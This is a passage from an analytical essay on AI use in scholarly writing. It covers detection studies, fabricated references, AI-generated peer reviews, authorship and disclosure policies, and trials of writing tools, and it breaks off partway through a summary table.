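None of these methods can distinguish a careful author who had a model polish her sentences from one who submitted a generated draft unread. Suppose one researcher writes a paper herself and asks a model to fix her English, and the model adds "crucial" and "underscores". Another pastes in a generated discussion section, deletes those two words because he knows they look suspicious, and checks nothing else. A word count would flag only the first researcher's paper.

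Nearly all the astronomers who declared AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing. But someone who had a model write whole sections has less reason to declare it, so these statements are poor evidence of whether or how the majority who declared nothing used AI. The NeurIPS organisers concede that authors who use AI heavily but believe they do so responsibly are "often indistinguishable" from those who break the rules.

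Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of South Korean biomedical papers from 2025 were written with help from a model, compared with 28% of British ones. Scientists writing in a second language have more to gain from a model, but Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use models just as often and be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. If so, part of the difference between countries comes from how scientists revise, though only from how they revise style.

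In samples of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI help in 68% of Discussion sections but only 32% of Methods sections. This kind of detection probably misses more AI use in Methods sections, because descriptions of laboratory procedure leave less room for telltale words such as "crucial". The gap could still mean that scientists let models interpret their results, which would be more worrying than help with grammar.

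### Chatbot phrases left in print

Some mistakes show that nobody revised a passage properly. The introduction to one article on lithium batteries began, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The article had several authors, and the journal that published it later retracted it.

In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) analyses the first 500 papers in a public collection of suspected cases, of which 449 are journal articles and 51 are conference papers. He found most of them by searching Google Scholar for typical chatbot phrases, and he read each one to rule out innocent uses, such as quoting a chatbot. A version of "Certainly, here is" appeared in 31.8% of the papers, and 49% mentioned the model's last update or the limits of its training data. Major academic publishers published about a fifth of the 500. Publishers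 corrected very few, and one correction left the chatbot's sentence in place.

These cases show that unread AI text gets into print, but not how often, because Glynn collected examples rather than sampling papers. They also include only the most careless authors and miss those who delete "Certainly, here is" but leave the rest of the AI text unchanged.

### References to works that don't exist

Language models also invent references, with plausible titles and the names of real scientists. An invented reference in a published paper is like the errors that researchers planted in some of the experiments, because the quality of the draft can't explain why the author kept it. It is also fairly easy to check, since it only requires finding out whether the cited work exists.

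According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), a team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist. By 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (up to about mid-February) it was one in 277.

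CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a team used software to find invented references. The software compared each reference with the official record for its identifier and filtered out probable formatting errors. It then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as invented only if none of them listed it. It flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references, in 2,810 papers. Its precision was 91%, so about one in eleven flagged references was probably not invented. The team did not measure how many invented references the software missed, and Practical Neurology notes that the study excluded references without PubMed identifiers.

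That exclusion probably matters a great deal. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a broader method on 111 million references from three preprint archives, where scientists post papers before journal review, and from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, used a model to clean up or set aside the titles that had no match, and searched for the rest on Google Scholar. Some real works still had no match, as was true before ChatGPT, so they counted only the increase over the earlier rate of unmatched references as invented.

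By August 2025, the increase amounted to 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% on the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.39% on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in a single month for PubMed Central alone, about twice as many as Topaz's team found in over three years. Topaz's team counted individual references that the software could not find anywhere. Zhao's estimate is a statistical excess of unmatched titles, so it would include any rise that had another cause. But it also covers references without identifiers, and references invented by a model may well lack them. Zhao's figures are probably a better guide to the size of the problem, though Topaz's are better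 evidence that it is growing.

In the Columbia audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two bad references. In one of the worst, a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team could check were invented. The invented references were all on the paper's narrow subject and credited to real urologists. The team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, so some of these references come from people who never meant to write an honest paper.

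An invented reference shows that the author didn't look up that source, but she may still have checked the argument. The rates are also low compared with those in experiments from 2023 to 2025, cited by Zhao and colleagues, in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. Authors either take few references from models, catch most of the invented ones, or use more accurate tools than those in the experiments.

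Later readers don't reliably catch what authors miss. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions. Some may have been real works missing from the databases, which editors had no reason to remove, so the rate for invented references could be lower. Checking that a reference exists is also easier than checking that it supports the sentence citing it, and a real paper that doesn't support the sentence would pass both audits.

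### More papers, and a weaker sign of quality

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how scientists' output changes after they start using language models. They analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024 and counted an author as an AI user from their first paper whose abstract looked AI-assisted. They compared these authors' output before and after that point with that of similar authors who showed no sign of AI use.

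Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The gains were largest for people who probably write English as a second language, which Kusumegi and colleagues guessed from names and institutions. Output rose by 43.0% on arXiv and by almost 90% on both bioRxiv and SSRN for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% across the three archives for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

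The study can't establish that AI caused the increase. A scientist with several projects ready to write up has more reason to try a model, and each extra paper is another chance to detect AI use. Still, the pattern makes sense if writing in English was holding people back. A biologist might spend weeks on the language of a paper that a native speaker could write in days, and a model can save her some of that time without necessarily changing what she has to say.

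When papers are written with AI, readers can no longer judge them as well by their prose. Kusumegi and colleagues measured each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to appear in a journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024.

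A reversal in both sets of data is hard to dismiss, even though long words and sentences are a crude measure of good prose, as is publication within 18 months of good research. One explanation is that complex prose used to come mostly from people who knew the subject and put in effort, because writing it took both. Another is that the most complex AI-assisted abstracts came from authors who left the model's wording alone and may have been equally casual about the research. The study doesn't measure how much anyone revised, so it can't test the second explanation.

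Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence against the idea that models pull scientists toward familiar work, a fear raised by Fourie's historian, whose model returned the familiar account of her subject. Scientists who adopted models were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in papers with invented references, where even the real references leaned toward prominent authors. Those papers come from people who checked less than most, so the pull toward famous names may depend on whether authors choose among a model's suggestions or simply accept them.

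### Peer reviews for an AI conference

A peer reviewer has to judge a paper as well as write about it, so a reviewer who relies on an AI draft may also rely on AI for the judgment. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can study them for AI use. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that Pangram classed 15,899 of roughly 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

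*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares AI and human reviews of about 9,000 papers that had at least one of each. Both kinds of review cover the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain a gap in scores. According to the abstract, the AI reviews scored papers a full point higher, but the detailed results give averages of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of 0.3.

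The reviews also differed in content when GPT-4o sorted their comments into categories. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance, while AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work). To judge clarity and relevance, a reviewer has to try to follow the paper and ask whether it matters, but a request for more detail on how to repeat the work could apply to almost any paper. If many reviewers submit AI drafts, authors will have less reason to write clearly and more reason to add technical detail.

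Emi argues that the higher scores show reviewers handing over their judgment, because the average score would not change if a model only reworded their opinions. That follows only if the same kinds of people write reviews with and without a model. Reviewers who are short of time or unsure of the subject may be both more lenient and more likely to use one. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), each reviewer had five papers to review in two weeks. A reviewer could also read a paper, decide on a score and have a model turn her notes into prose, and a detector might well class the result as fully AI-generated.

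Detector error is unlikely to explain the 21% of reviews classed as fully AI-generated. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, but he tested it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classed none of them that way. Even if it misclassified one human-written review in every 1,000, that would account for only about 75 of the 15,899 reviews it flagged.

The old reviews contained no AI text, so they can't show how well Pangram separates a fully generated review from a heavily edited one. The NeurIPS organisers found that the share of their submissions Pangram flagged in full depended heavily on passage length. It fell from 28.2% with the usual passages of 250 to 350 words to 2.2% with passages of about 100 words, although Pangram also missed more AI text with the shorter passages. Pangram's results are therefore much better evidence that a model was involved than of how much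 the reviewer contributed.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also says that reviewers who used AI-generated reviews had good reason to be careful because ICLR prohibited them. ICLR in fact allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content, but warned that a review generated from scratch could breach its ethics code through false statements or a loss of confidentiality. After the complaints about AI reviews, ICLR (2025) said it would use detectors only to find suspicious cases and would act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

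To find out what a model changed in a review, researchers would need the reviewer's own assessment from before she used it. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires reviewers who use AI to submit that assessment, along with their exchanges with the model. Some reviewers may ask a model to write the assessment too. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that 506 reviewers for ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, broke rules on AI use that they had explicitly agreed to follow.

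## Authorship rules and the dispute over writing as thinking in science

Many medical journals take their authorship rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets four criteria in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must have:

1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
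2. drafted the work or reviewed it "critically for important intellectual content";
3. approved the version that the journal will publish; and
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, including making sure that someone investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' recommendations, everyone listed as an author must meet all four authorship criteria. The second, which requires drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content, is the difficult one for a researcher who starts from an AI draft.

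### One researcher and a lightly edited draft

Suppose a cardiologist designs a trial of a blood-pressure drug, runs it and analyses the results. She gives a model her tables and a two-line request, gets back a complete manuscript, changes a dozen words and submits it as the only author.

A researcher who worked on a clinical trial meets the first ICMJE authorship criterion through that work, the third by approving the text and the fourth by agreeing to answer for it. She didn't draft the paper in any ordinary sense, so she meets the second only if she reviewed it critically. For example, the discussion section might claim that the drug prevents strokes when the trial measured only blood pressure. If she looked for such problems and found none, she qualifies, even though she changed only a dozen words. If she read only for typos, she doesn't, because under ICMJE rules proofreading and language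 editing alone don't earn authorship.

A paper can therefore satisfy the criteria even if none of its authors drafted it. Even before AI, a senior researcher could qualify by critically reviewing a colleague's draft. If the cardiologist doesn't meet the criteria, the paper would have no qualified author until she reviewed it properly, because ICMJE also rules out the chatbot, which can't be responsible for the work.

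ICMJE leaves it to authors to decide who qualifies for authorship and says that this is not the editor's role, so nobody is likely to hold a sole author to the criteria. She has to rely on her own opinion of how well she reviewed the AI draft, which may be too generous. Most of the physicians who missed planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients still considered the drafts safe.

The first criterion also becomes doubtful when software does the research as well as the writing. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that such software can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. The scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose what it contributed and answer questions about the work. On this view, authorship depends mostly on accountability, and a scientist can't answer many questions about a paper she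 doesn't understand.

### What authors have to disclose

The main rule-making bodies agree that AI can't be an author and that people must answer for what it writes. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took this position early, in *Authorship and AI tools* (2023). An AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper, and it has no legal standing to declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. COPE asks authors to disclose AI use in writing, images and data analysis.

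ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance in January. In *Use of AI by Authors*, it tells authors to describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, and to "carefully review and edit" what the model produces. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, and help with data or figures in the methods section. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

Publishers differ more over which uses are acceptable. Springer Nature sorts them by risk in its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. Green uses, such as polishing language, are permitted. Amber uses, such as drafting explanatory summaries and extensive writing support, need human checking and disclosure. Red uses, such as inventing citations and presenting a model's conclusions as a person's own, are forbidden. Springer Nature also tells authors not to have AI write entire manuscripts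 or interpret data. The cardiologist would break that rule even if she checked every line and disclosed everything, but she could still be a legitimate author under ICMJE's rules. It is less clear whether having a model draft one section at a time would also break it.

Springer Nature now wants authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing", which an earlier policy, headed *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted from disclosure. A good argument for the change is that "light editing" has no clear boundary, as Glynn, who collected the papers with chatbot phrases left in them, argues in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. In the student essay study, one request to revise for grammar reversed a student's reason for opposing self-driving cars, though she could have called it light editing in good faith.

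Other rules have become more permissive. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned text generated by language models from its 2026 papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces that authors may now use such text if they disclose it and take full responsibility. The new rule may be easier to apply because organisers can hold authors responsible for a sentence without proving who wrote it.

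### What researchers disclose in practice

Many researchers don't know what these rules require. In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what to disclose (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). Only 36% kept a record of their AI use, and 44% worried that disclosing it would make others think less of their work. One respondent, unsure what to disclose, tried to make sure nobody could detect their AI use.

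Researchers have reason to worry about disclosing their use of generative AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) cites studies in which disclosure reduced trust in scholarly work, so an honest author may be trusted less than one who used AI in the same way without disclosing it.

Of the Oxford respondents, 80% said they always cross-checked AI output for reliability. But people tend to overstate such habits in surveys, and cross-checking can mean anything from looking up a reference to reading the whole source.

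Library Learning Space (2025) summarises a *Nature* poll of 5,000 researchers, who generally found it acceptable to use chatbots to help prepare manuscripts. But relatively few said they had done so, and those who had often hadn't disclosed it.

He and Bu (2025) examined the effect of journal AI policies using 5.2 million papers in 5,114 journals. About 70% of the journals had adopted a policy, but AI-assisted writing had grown just as much in those journals as in the rest. Most of the policies ask authors to disclose AI use, not to avoid it, so this is weak evidence that they failed. The disclosure rate is a better test, and it was low. He and Bu found that roughly 0.1% of a sample of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed any use of AI in writing. By early 2025, there was about one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI-assisted writing.

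Getting everyone to disclose AI use would solve only part of the problem. If most papers carry the sentence "We used AI to prepare this manuscript", readers learn almost nothing from it about any particular paper. Fourie wants authors to name the task they delegated to AI, such as correcting grammar, proposing claims or summarising evidence. He admits that readers can't check such a statement either, and wants journals to focus on checking the links between claims and evidence.

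### The argument that writing is thinking

Many scholars argue that scientists form their thoughts partly by writing, rather than only recording thoughts they have already had. If they are right, a scientist who has a model write for her and then checks the result may lose some of that thinking. *Nature Reviews Bioengineering* titled a 2025 editorial "Writing is thinking", but the idea is much older than language models.

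Fourie reviews several versions of the claim that writing is a form of thinking. In 1985 the economist Deirdre McCloskey rejected the idea that content and expression are separate, arguing that writers discover the details of an argument only by writing it out, and often find a flaw in its foundations on the way. Richard Menary went further in 2007 and argued that marks on a page can become part of a person's thinking, because working on them lets her complete tasks, such as long division, that she couldn't do in her head. Keith Oatley and Maja Djikic (2008) similarly described expert writers as people who put their thoughts into symbols and then work on the symbols.

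Suppose a biologist vaguely believes that a gene is connected with a disease. To write the sentence, she has to decide whether the gene "causes" the disease, "contributes to" it or just "often occurs with" it, and she may go back to her data to decide. If a model writes the sentence, it also picks the verb. She can change the verb, but only if she notices that there was a choice to make.

Some experimental evidence supports this view. A meta-analysis of 56 school experiments, which Fourie cites, found that writing about science, social studies or mathematics improved learning by an average of about 0.30 standard deviations. But schoolchildren are still learning the material, while an experienced scientist may already have worked out what she wants to say. The experiments also don't separate composing sentences from revising them or getting feedback, so they can't show which part of writing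 a person has to do herself.

### Which parts of writing build judgment

Fourie accepts that writing helps to form an argument, but he thinks some parts of it help more than others. He divides writing into seven tasks. His case depends mainly on the difference between putting a point the author has already settled into good sentences and putting a vague problem into explicit words for the first time. He argues that a scientist can delegate the first task and keep the second.

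He treats judgment as a skill that fades with disuse and grows with practice:

judgment next year = (1 − δ) × judgment now + what the author learns from this paper.

Here δ is the rate at which judgment fades. The author learns by formulating the problem herself, revising, checking claims against sources and getting feedback. If a model formulates the problem, she loses the first kind of practice, and she may do less of the other three because the answer already looks polished. She may lose very little if she has already formulated the problem and uses a model only to improve her sentences.

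Whether to delegate then depends on how much weight, ω, someone gives to the author's later judgment:

total value = quality of this paper + ω × judgment next year.

For example, suppose an AI draft raises the quality of a paper by 5 points and lowers the author's later judgment by 2. An editor who cares only about this paper sets ω, the weight on later judgment, at zero and counts a gain of 5. A university that is training the author might set ω at 3 and count a loss of 1. The editor and the university could therefore want different rules even if they agree on the facts.

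Fourie's best evidence for this trade-off comes from mathematics. In the high-school experiment where access to plain GPT-4 lowered later exam scores, another group had a version that gave guided help and withheld answers. These students did even better during practice and avoided most of the later loss. The closest test with essays, at Middlebury, gives him less support. It found no such loss, but it couldn't rule one out because too few students let ChatGPT do the work.

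McCloskey's objection is harder to answer. If composing an argument and judging it are the same activity, nobody can delegate one and keep the other. Fourie concedes that he can't fully answer this. He thinks the two are easiest to separate in a routine description of methods and hardest in an original argument from uncertain evidence. Holzwarth and colleagues found more signs of AI help in Discussion sections. If that isn't just a quirk of detection, scientists may be delegating in the wrong places by Fourie's standard.

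### What a model gives to people who write English slowly

A ban on AI drafting would burden some scientists much more than others. Fourie describes a researcher with good data who needs three hours to write a page that a native speaker writes in one, and whose reviewers still complain about her English. He cites an eight-country survey of researchers with one publication in English. Respondents from countries ranked moderate or low in English proficiency were about 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to say that a journal had rejected their work because of its language.

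His earlier calculation of how many versions of an argument an author has time to try also applies here:

versions = total hours / (hours to write one + hours to check it).

Suppose two scientists, only one of them a native speaker, each have 40 hours to write and check versions of a text. Checking a version takes either of them one hour. Writing one takes the native speaker three hours and her colleague nine, so she can try ten versions and her colleague can try four. If a model cuts the writing time to one hour for both, each can try 20, which is twice as many as before for the native speaker and five times as many for her colleague.

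The calculation assumes that the second scientist judges English drafts as accurately as the first, which may be wrong. It also treats the versions as independent, though versions from one model tend to be similar. The studies of preprints measure how many papers scientists produce, not whether they choose better arguments. Some of the apparent gain for second-language writers could come from detection errors. Fourie cites a test in which AI detectors wrongly flagged most of the essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, though nobody has checked whether the methods used on preprints produce the same error.

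Experiments on hiring and start-up investment provide better evidence. Giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators 4 to 9% less accurate at identifying the strong ones, presumably because everyone's prose looked good. For applicants from non-English-speaking countries, accuracy rose, because poor English had made some of them look weaker than they were. If a journal required researchers to write unaided, poor English would still put some of them at this disadvantage.

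### Writing one's own account first

Fourie proposes an order of work that tries to keep both benefits. Before asking for any finished prose, the author writes down her question, main claim, evidence, causal reasoning and remaining doubts. These notes don't have to be elegant, and the proposal doesn't require them to be in English. She can then ask a model for several incompatible explanations and the evidence that would distinguish them. She checks the claims against primary sources, preferably before she sees which explanation the model recommends. The model also criticises her account and helps with the language.

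If the cardiologist had worked this way, she would have her own statement of what the trial found, and a claim about strokes would stand out because she had never made it. Her notes would also give her co-authors, or an investigator, some evidence that the reasoning was hers.

Fourie doesn't claim to have proven that writing one's own account first helps. His prediction that a first draft acts as a reference point hasn't been tested on scholars. In one of the closest experiments, advisers gave people persuasive explanations of data, and reasoning privately beforehand reduced the persuasion only slightly, by an amount that could have been chance. Beginners may also need a worked example before they can write a useful account of their own. Fourie says people should abandon the practice if it turns out to give no protection.

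Fourie's own paper illustrates the problem. He discloses that he used several Claude models and OpenAI's Codex to map the literature, derive the mathematics, draft and revise, and that he checked the cited claims and formal results himself. He calls the disclosure "a promise, not a proof." It lists the tasks, as he recommends, but not their order, which matters most in his argument, so a reader can't tell whether his own account came first.

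### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried another approach for 2027. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observes that AI is more frequently doing almost all the work behind results comparable in quality to papers at major theory conferences. STOC is concerned less about bad papers than about people who can now solve important open problems without understanding them, and then can't answer basic questions at the conference.

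STOC's organisers also expected too many submissions to discuss properly, so they limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission and made all the papers public. Authors and reviewers may both use language models, but the organisers expect them to disclose how, and suggest a paragraph on "AI methodology" even in papers that used no AI. The organisers call these policies experiments.

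Even with the cap, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. There might have been many more without the cap, since submissions to ICLR tripled to 60,000 in a year.

STOC's most unusual requirement is a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the paper. The talk should cover the problem and why it matters, the ideas behind the proofs, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. AI may help with the slides and editing, but a human author has to give the talk. Authors can't use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

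Requiring an author to speak for 20 minutes tests what she knows about the result, however she produced the text. She may fail if she wrote every word but can't explain why a step of the proof works, and she may pass if a model found the proof and wrote the paper but she has studied the proof well enough to explain it. Reviewers don't need an AI detector, and an author who writes English slowly can use as much help with the paper as she likes, although she still has to speak.

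The test has gaps. An author could rehearse a script that a model wrote, and reviewers can't ask a recorded author unexpected questions. Only one author has to appear, so the video gives no evidence about the others. Watching every video once would take 555 to 830 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. That is feasible, but reviewers may well open only the videos of papers that already look suspicious. A short live interview about those papers would be harder to fake.

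The method also suits mathematics better than most subjects. A proof is either valid or not, so an author who can explain each step knows most of what matters about it. But Fourie's historian could understand every sentence of the model's draft, record an excellent talk on the familiar explanation, and never mention the document that doesn't fit.

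## Trials of ways to keep writers revising

STOC's video tests an author's understanding after the paper is finished. Designers of writing software have tried to step in earlier, while the writer is still deciding what to keep. The trials below mostly change the tool, whereas in previous experiments researchers rewarded originality or had people write first and use AI afterwards.

### Comments attached to passages

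A chatbot asked to improve an essay often returns a new version, which the writer can paste over the old one. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Microsoft Word add-in that instead returns comments, each attached to the words it concerns. The model has to quote those words exactly. If they occur more than once, the software widens the quotation to the sentence and then the paragraph until it matches only one place. It discards any comment on text that isn't in the document.

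Twenty-two students each revised four essays, two with the comments and two with a chat window, and had eight minutes per essay. The essays were average samples from an American college admissions test, not the students' own work. With each tool, students worked on grammar, word choice and style in one essay and on argument and organisation in the other.

In the grammar and style task, students using the comments pasted an average of 35 words at a time and changed 6.8% of the essay, compared with 199 words and 22.5% for the chat window. When they worked on the argument, they again pasted less at a time (69 words against 186), but the share of the essay changed did not differ significantly. One student said of the chat window, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay."

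Students agreed much more strongly that they were the main contributor when they had used the comments. They also rated the work as more mentally demanding, at 81 out of 100 compared with 52 for the chat window. Lou and colleagues regard this effort as useful because it came from deciding on each change separately.

That would be more convincing if the essays had turned out better. Lou and colleagues conclude that the quality of revision was comparable, but they report no ratings of the revised essays. Someone who changed 6.8% of an essay may have fixed its mistakes and left the good sentences alone, or may have run out of time with half the mistakes uncorrected. The researchers had chosen essays with similar numbers of errors, so counting the remaining errors would have helped show which had happened.

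### A tool built around the stages of writing

Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues (2025), in *AI in the Writing Process*, randomly divided 90 undergraduates into three equal groups and had raters judge their finished essays. They asked each student for 800 to 1,000 words on advertising, based on a set of sources. One group used Script&Shift, a tool that some of the researchers had designed earlier. It lets writers build a text from movable sections and use separate AI assistants for tasks such as brainstorming, adding detail and giving feedback. Another group used a chatbot running the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third had no AI.

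To look for knowledge transforming rather than retelling of sources, the raters sorted the content into six kinds, ranging from repeating a source to evaluating it. Essays written with Script&Shift contained more analysis, such as inferences that went beyond the source, than those of either other group, and more evaluation than the chatbot group's essays. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they combined sources or applied them to the real world.

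These results are encouraging but fairly weak. The researchers made many comparisons and don't report correcting for them, and the groups' scores on an exam rubric did not clearly differ. The raters also coded whole essays regardless of who wrote each sentence, so Claude may have supplied some of the analysis.

Students who used Script&Shift rated their control over the writing at 6.59 out of 7, which is oddly higher than the 5.83 from those who wrote without AI. The chatbot group rated their control at 3.34, which is hard to reconcile with their agreeing, for the most part, that the AI had not replaced their writing (6.07 out of 7). Siddiqui and colleagues don't report how demanding students found each tool, so we can't tell whether working in stages with Script&Shift took more effort, as the comments in Word did.

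### Text that looks unfinished

A tool can also supply text that is awkward to use without revising it. Zhou and Sterman (2024) tried this in *Ai.llude* with 27 creative writers, who each spent about an hour on a short story. The writers could ask for a fluent continuation or for four unrelated fragments of about 15 words each: a plot turn, a setting detail, a minor background event and a joking continuation. Early fragments had no punctuation or capital letters, but testers found them too hard to read.

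On average, writers kept 60% of the words in a fluent continuation but 16% of those in a set of fragments. They also made more insertions and deletions in the fragments (795 compared with 444). But much of the difference in words kept follows from the design. A writer who chose one of the four fragments, left it unchanged and deleted the others would keep about 25% of the words without rewriting anything.

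Choosing can still be valuable. One writer found the fragments useful for trying to "compare different paths for the plot of my story", which is part of planning. Others deleted every word but took an idea, which counts as no use when measured by words kept. But nobody rated the stories, and the writers chose which kind of suggestion to request, so they may have asked for fragments when they needed ideas and for a continuation when they needed a sentence.

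Writers also found the fragments messier and less pleasant to use, and several preferred the fluent text when they were stuck. Rewriting more did not clearly make the story feel more like their own, since the two were only weakly correlated (0.1 to 0.3).

Telling people that a fluent text isn't finished may be enough to keep them revising it. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, tested this on 903 office workers, who reviewed a proposal for reducing requests to an IT department. The proposal had two basic flaws. It planned a self-help website but no way of directing employees to it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of a fall in requests. One group read a rough version, another read a version polished by AI, and a third read the polished version marked "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

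Polishing the proposal made reviewers 22% less likely to point out that it lacked a plan for getting employees to the site, and 15% less likely to point out its poor measure of success. They spent 62% longer on the polished version, so they weren't just skimming. Managers and people over 45 were about equally likely to notice the flaws in either version, possibly because they had seen more bad proposals.

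The label reduced the share of reviewers who thought the polished proposal was close to final from 37% to 21%, and they became as willing to criticise it as the rough version. It did not harm the author's reputation, since 69% thought she had put in a lot of effort, compared with 64% without the label. Atlassian describes the problem as almost entirely solved, but gives no figures for how many flaws the third group found. Reviewers who are willing to criticise a proposal can still miss its flaws. The request for feedback may also have mattered more than the label.

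The reviewers were reading someone else's proposal, not revising a draft they had requested. A writer who has just asked a model for a draft already knows it is a draft, so the label may do little for her, though it could do more for a colleague she sends the draft to.

### Showing writers how much they have kept

Welzel and Vincent built their editor to show writers how AI text influences their own, which they might otherwise miss. The writer pastes any AI text she has consulted into a side panel, and a set of bars rises or falls as her own text becomes more or less similar to it. Four students tried it while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice and describing their thoughts aloud.

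One student saw a bar jump after pasting in AI text, and another tried to lower the bars. A third decided from the display that they could "rely more on" the AI. This student normally ran finished papers through AI detectors and thought the bars would save time.

The trial had four students and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the display changes how people write, and Welzel and Vincent present it only as a first exploration. Even in a larger trial, similarity scores wouldn't show whether a writer had checked anything, so the display could lead people to disguise AI text with synonyms instead of checking whether it is right.

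### Limiting the number of requests

Christenson and colleagues compared three groups of eight students. One group had unlimited access to a chatbot, one was limited to three prompts with replies of up to 100 words, and one had no AI. Everyone wrote at least 300 words on whether colleges should encourage people to study what interests them or what leads to jobs.

Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The other six in the unlimited group were unsure. Some may have worried about breaking a rule on AI use, which is different from feeling that the essay wasn't theirs.

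The limit also seemed to direct students toward bigger changes. Students with limited prompts used 35% of them for major revisions, while students with unlimited access used 36% of theirs for minor ones. But the limited group sent only about 20 prompts altogether, so 35% is about seven requests. The researchers also counted asking the chatbot to rewrite the whole essay as a major revision. A student who does that may be using a limited prompt strategically, but the chatbot does the revising.

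Average grades were almost identical, at 88.4% with limited chatbot access, 89.4% with unlimited access and 88.7% without AI. Students with limited access took about five minutes longer than those without AI, and students with unlimited access took longer still. The limited group's chatbot also gave only general guidance, so we can't tell whether any benefit came from the cap on prompts or from the kind of help. Outside a laboratory, a student who runs out of prompts can open another chatbot.

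### Suggestions in the writer's own style

The last approach is to make AI text fit the writer better. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach" called Emma. Half first supplied a writing sample. GPT-4o listed five features of the sample's style, and the tool used the list when suggesting sentences.

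Personalisation raised people's sense of ownership by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale across all three tasks, including the email, which everyone wrote without suggestions. Based on the group averages in the appendix, the gain was roughly 0.1 points for the email, 0.3 for the proposal and 0.9 for the cover letter, about twice the overall average. People probably care most about sounding like themselves in a cover letter.

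People with personalised suggestions felt more like the author than people with ordinary suggestions did, but AI text made up about five percentage points more of their writing. They made no more edits, reported about the same effort, and wrote texts of the same rated quality.

Emma suggested "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact" to an applicant whose sample was a formal personal statement. The applicant might accept this sentence because it sounds like her, without asking whether it is true or informative to an employer. If it had sounded wrong, she might have stopped to think. Zhou and Sterman made their fragments fit badly to encourage such pauses, whereas personalisation makes them less likely.

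An experiment could still show that personalisation is useful. Matching a writer's style may save her tedious work if she has already checked the draft's content. However, she has to give the tool a sample of her writing, and she may find it harder to notice which sentences still need checking.

### Which trials measured better revision

To show that a tool improves revision, researchers need to know whether the writer fixed what was wrong with the draft and kept what was right. The table lists what each trial found about the text itself.

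| Trial | Effect on the writing | Quality of the final text | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Smaller pastes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | More analysis | No clear difference | Not reported |
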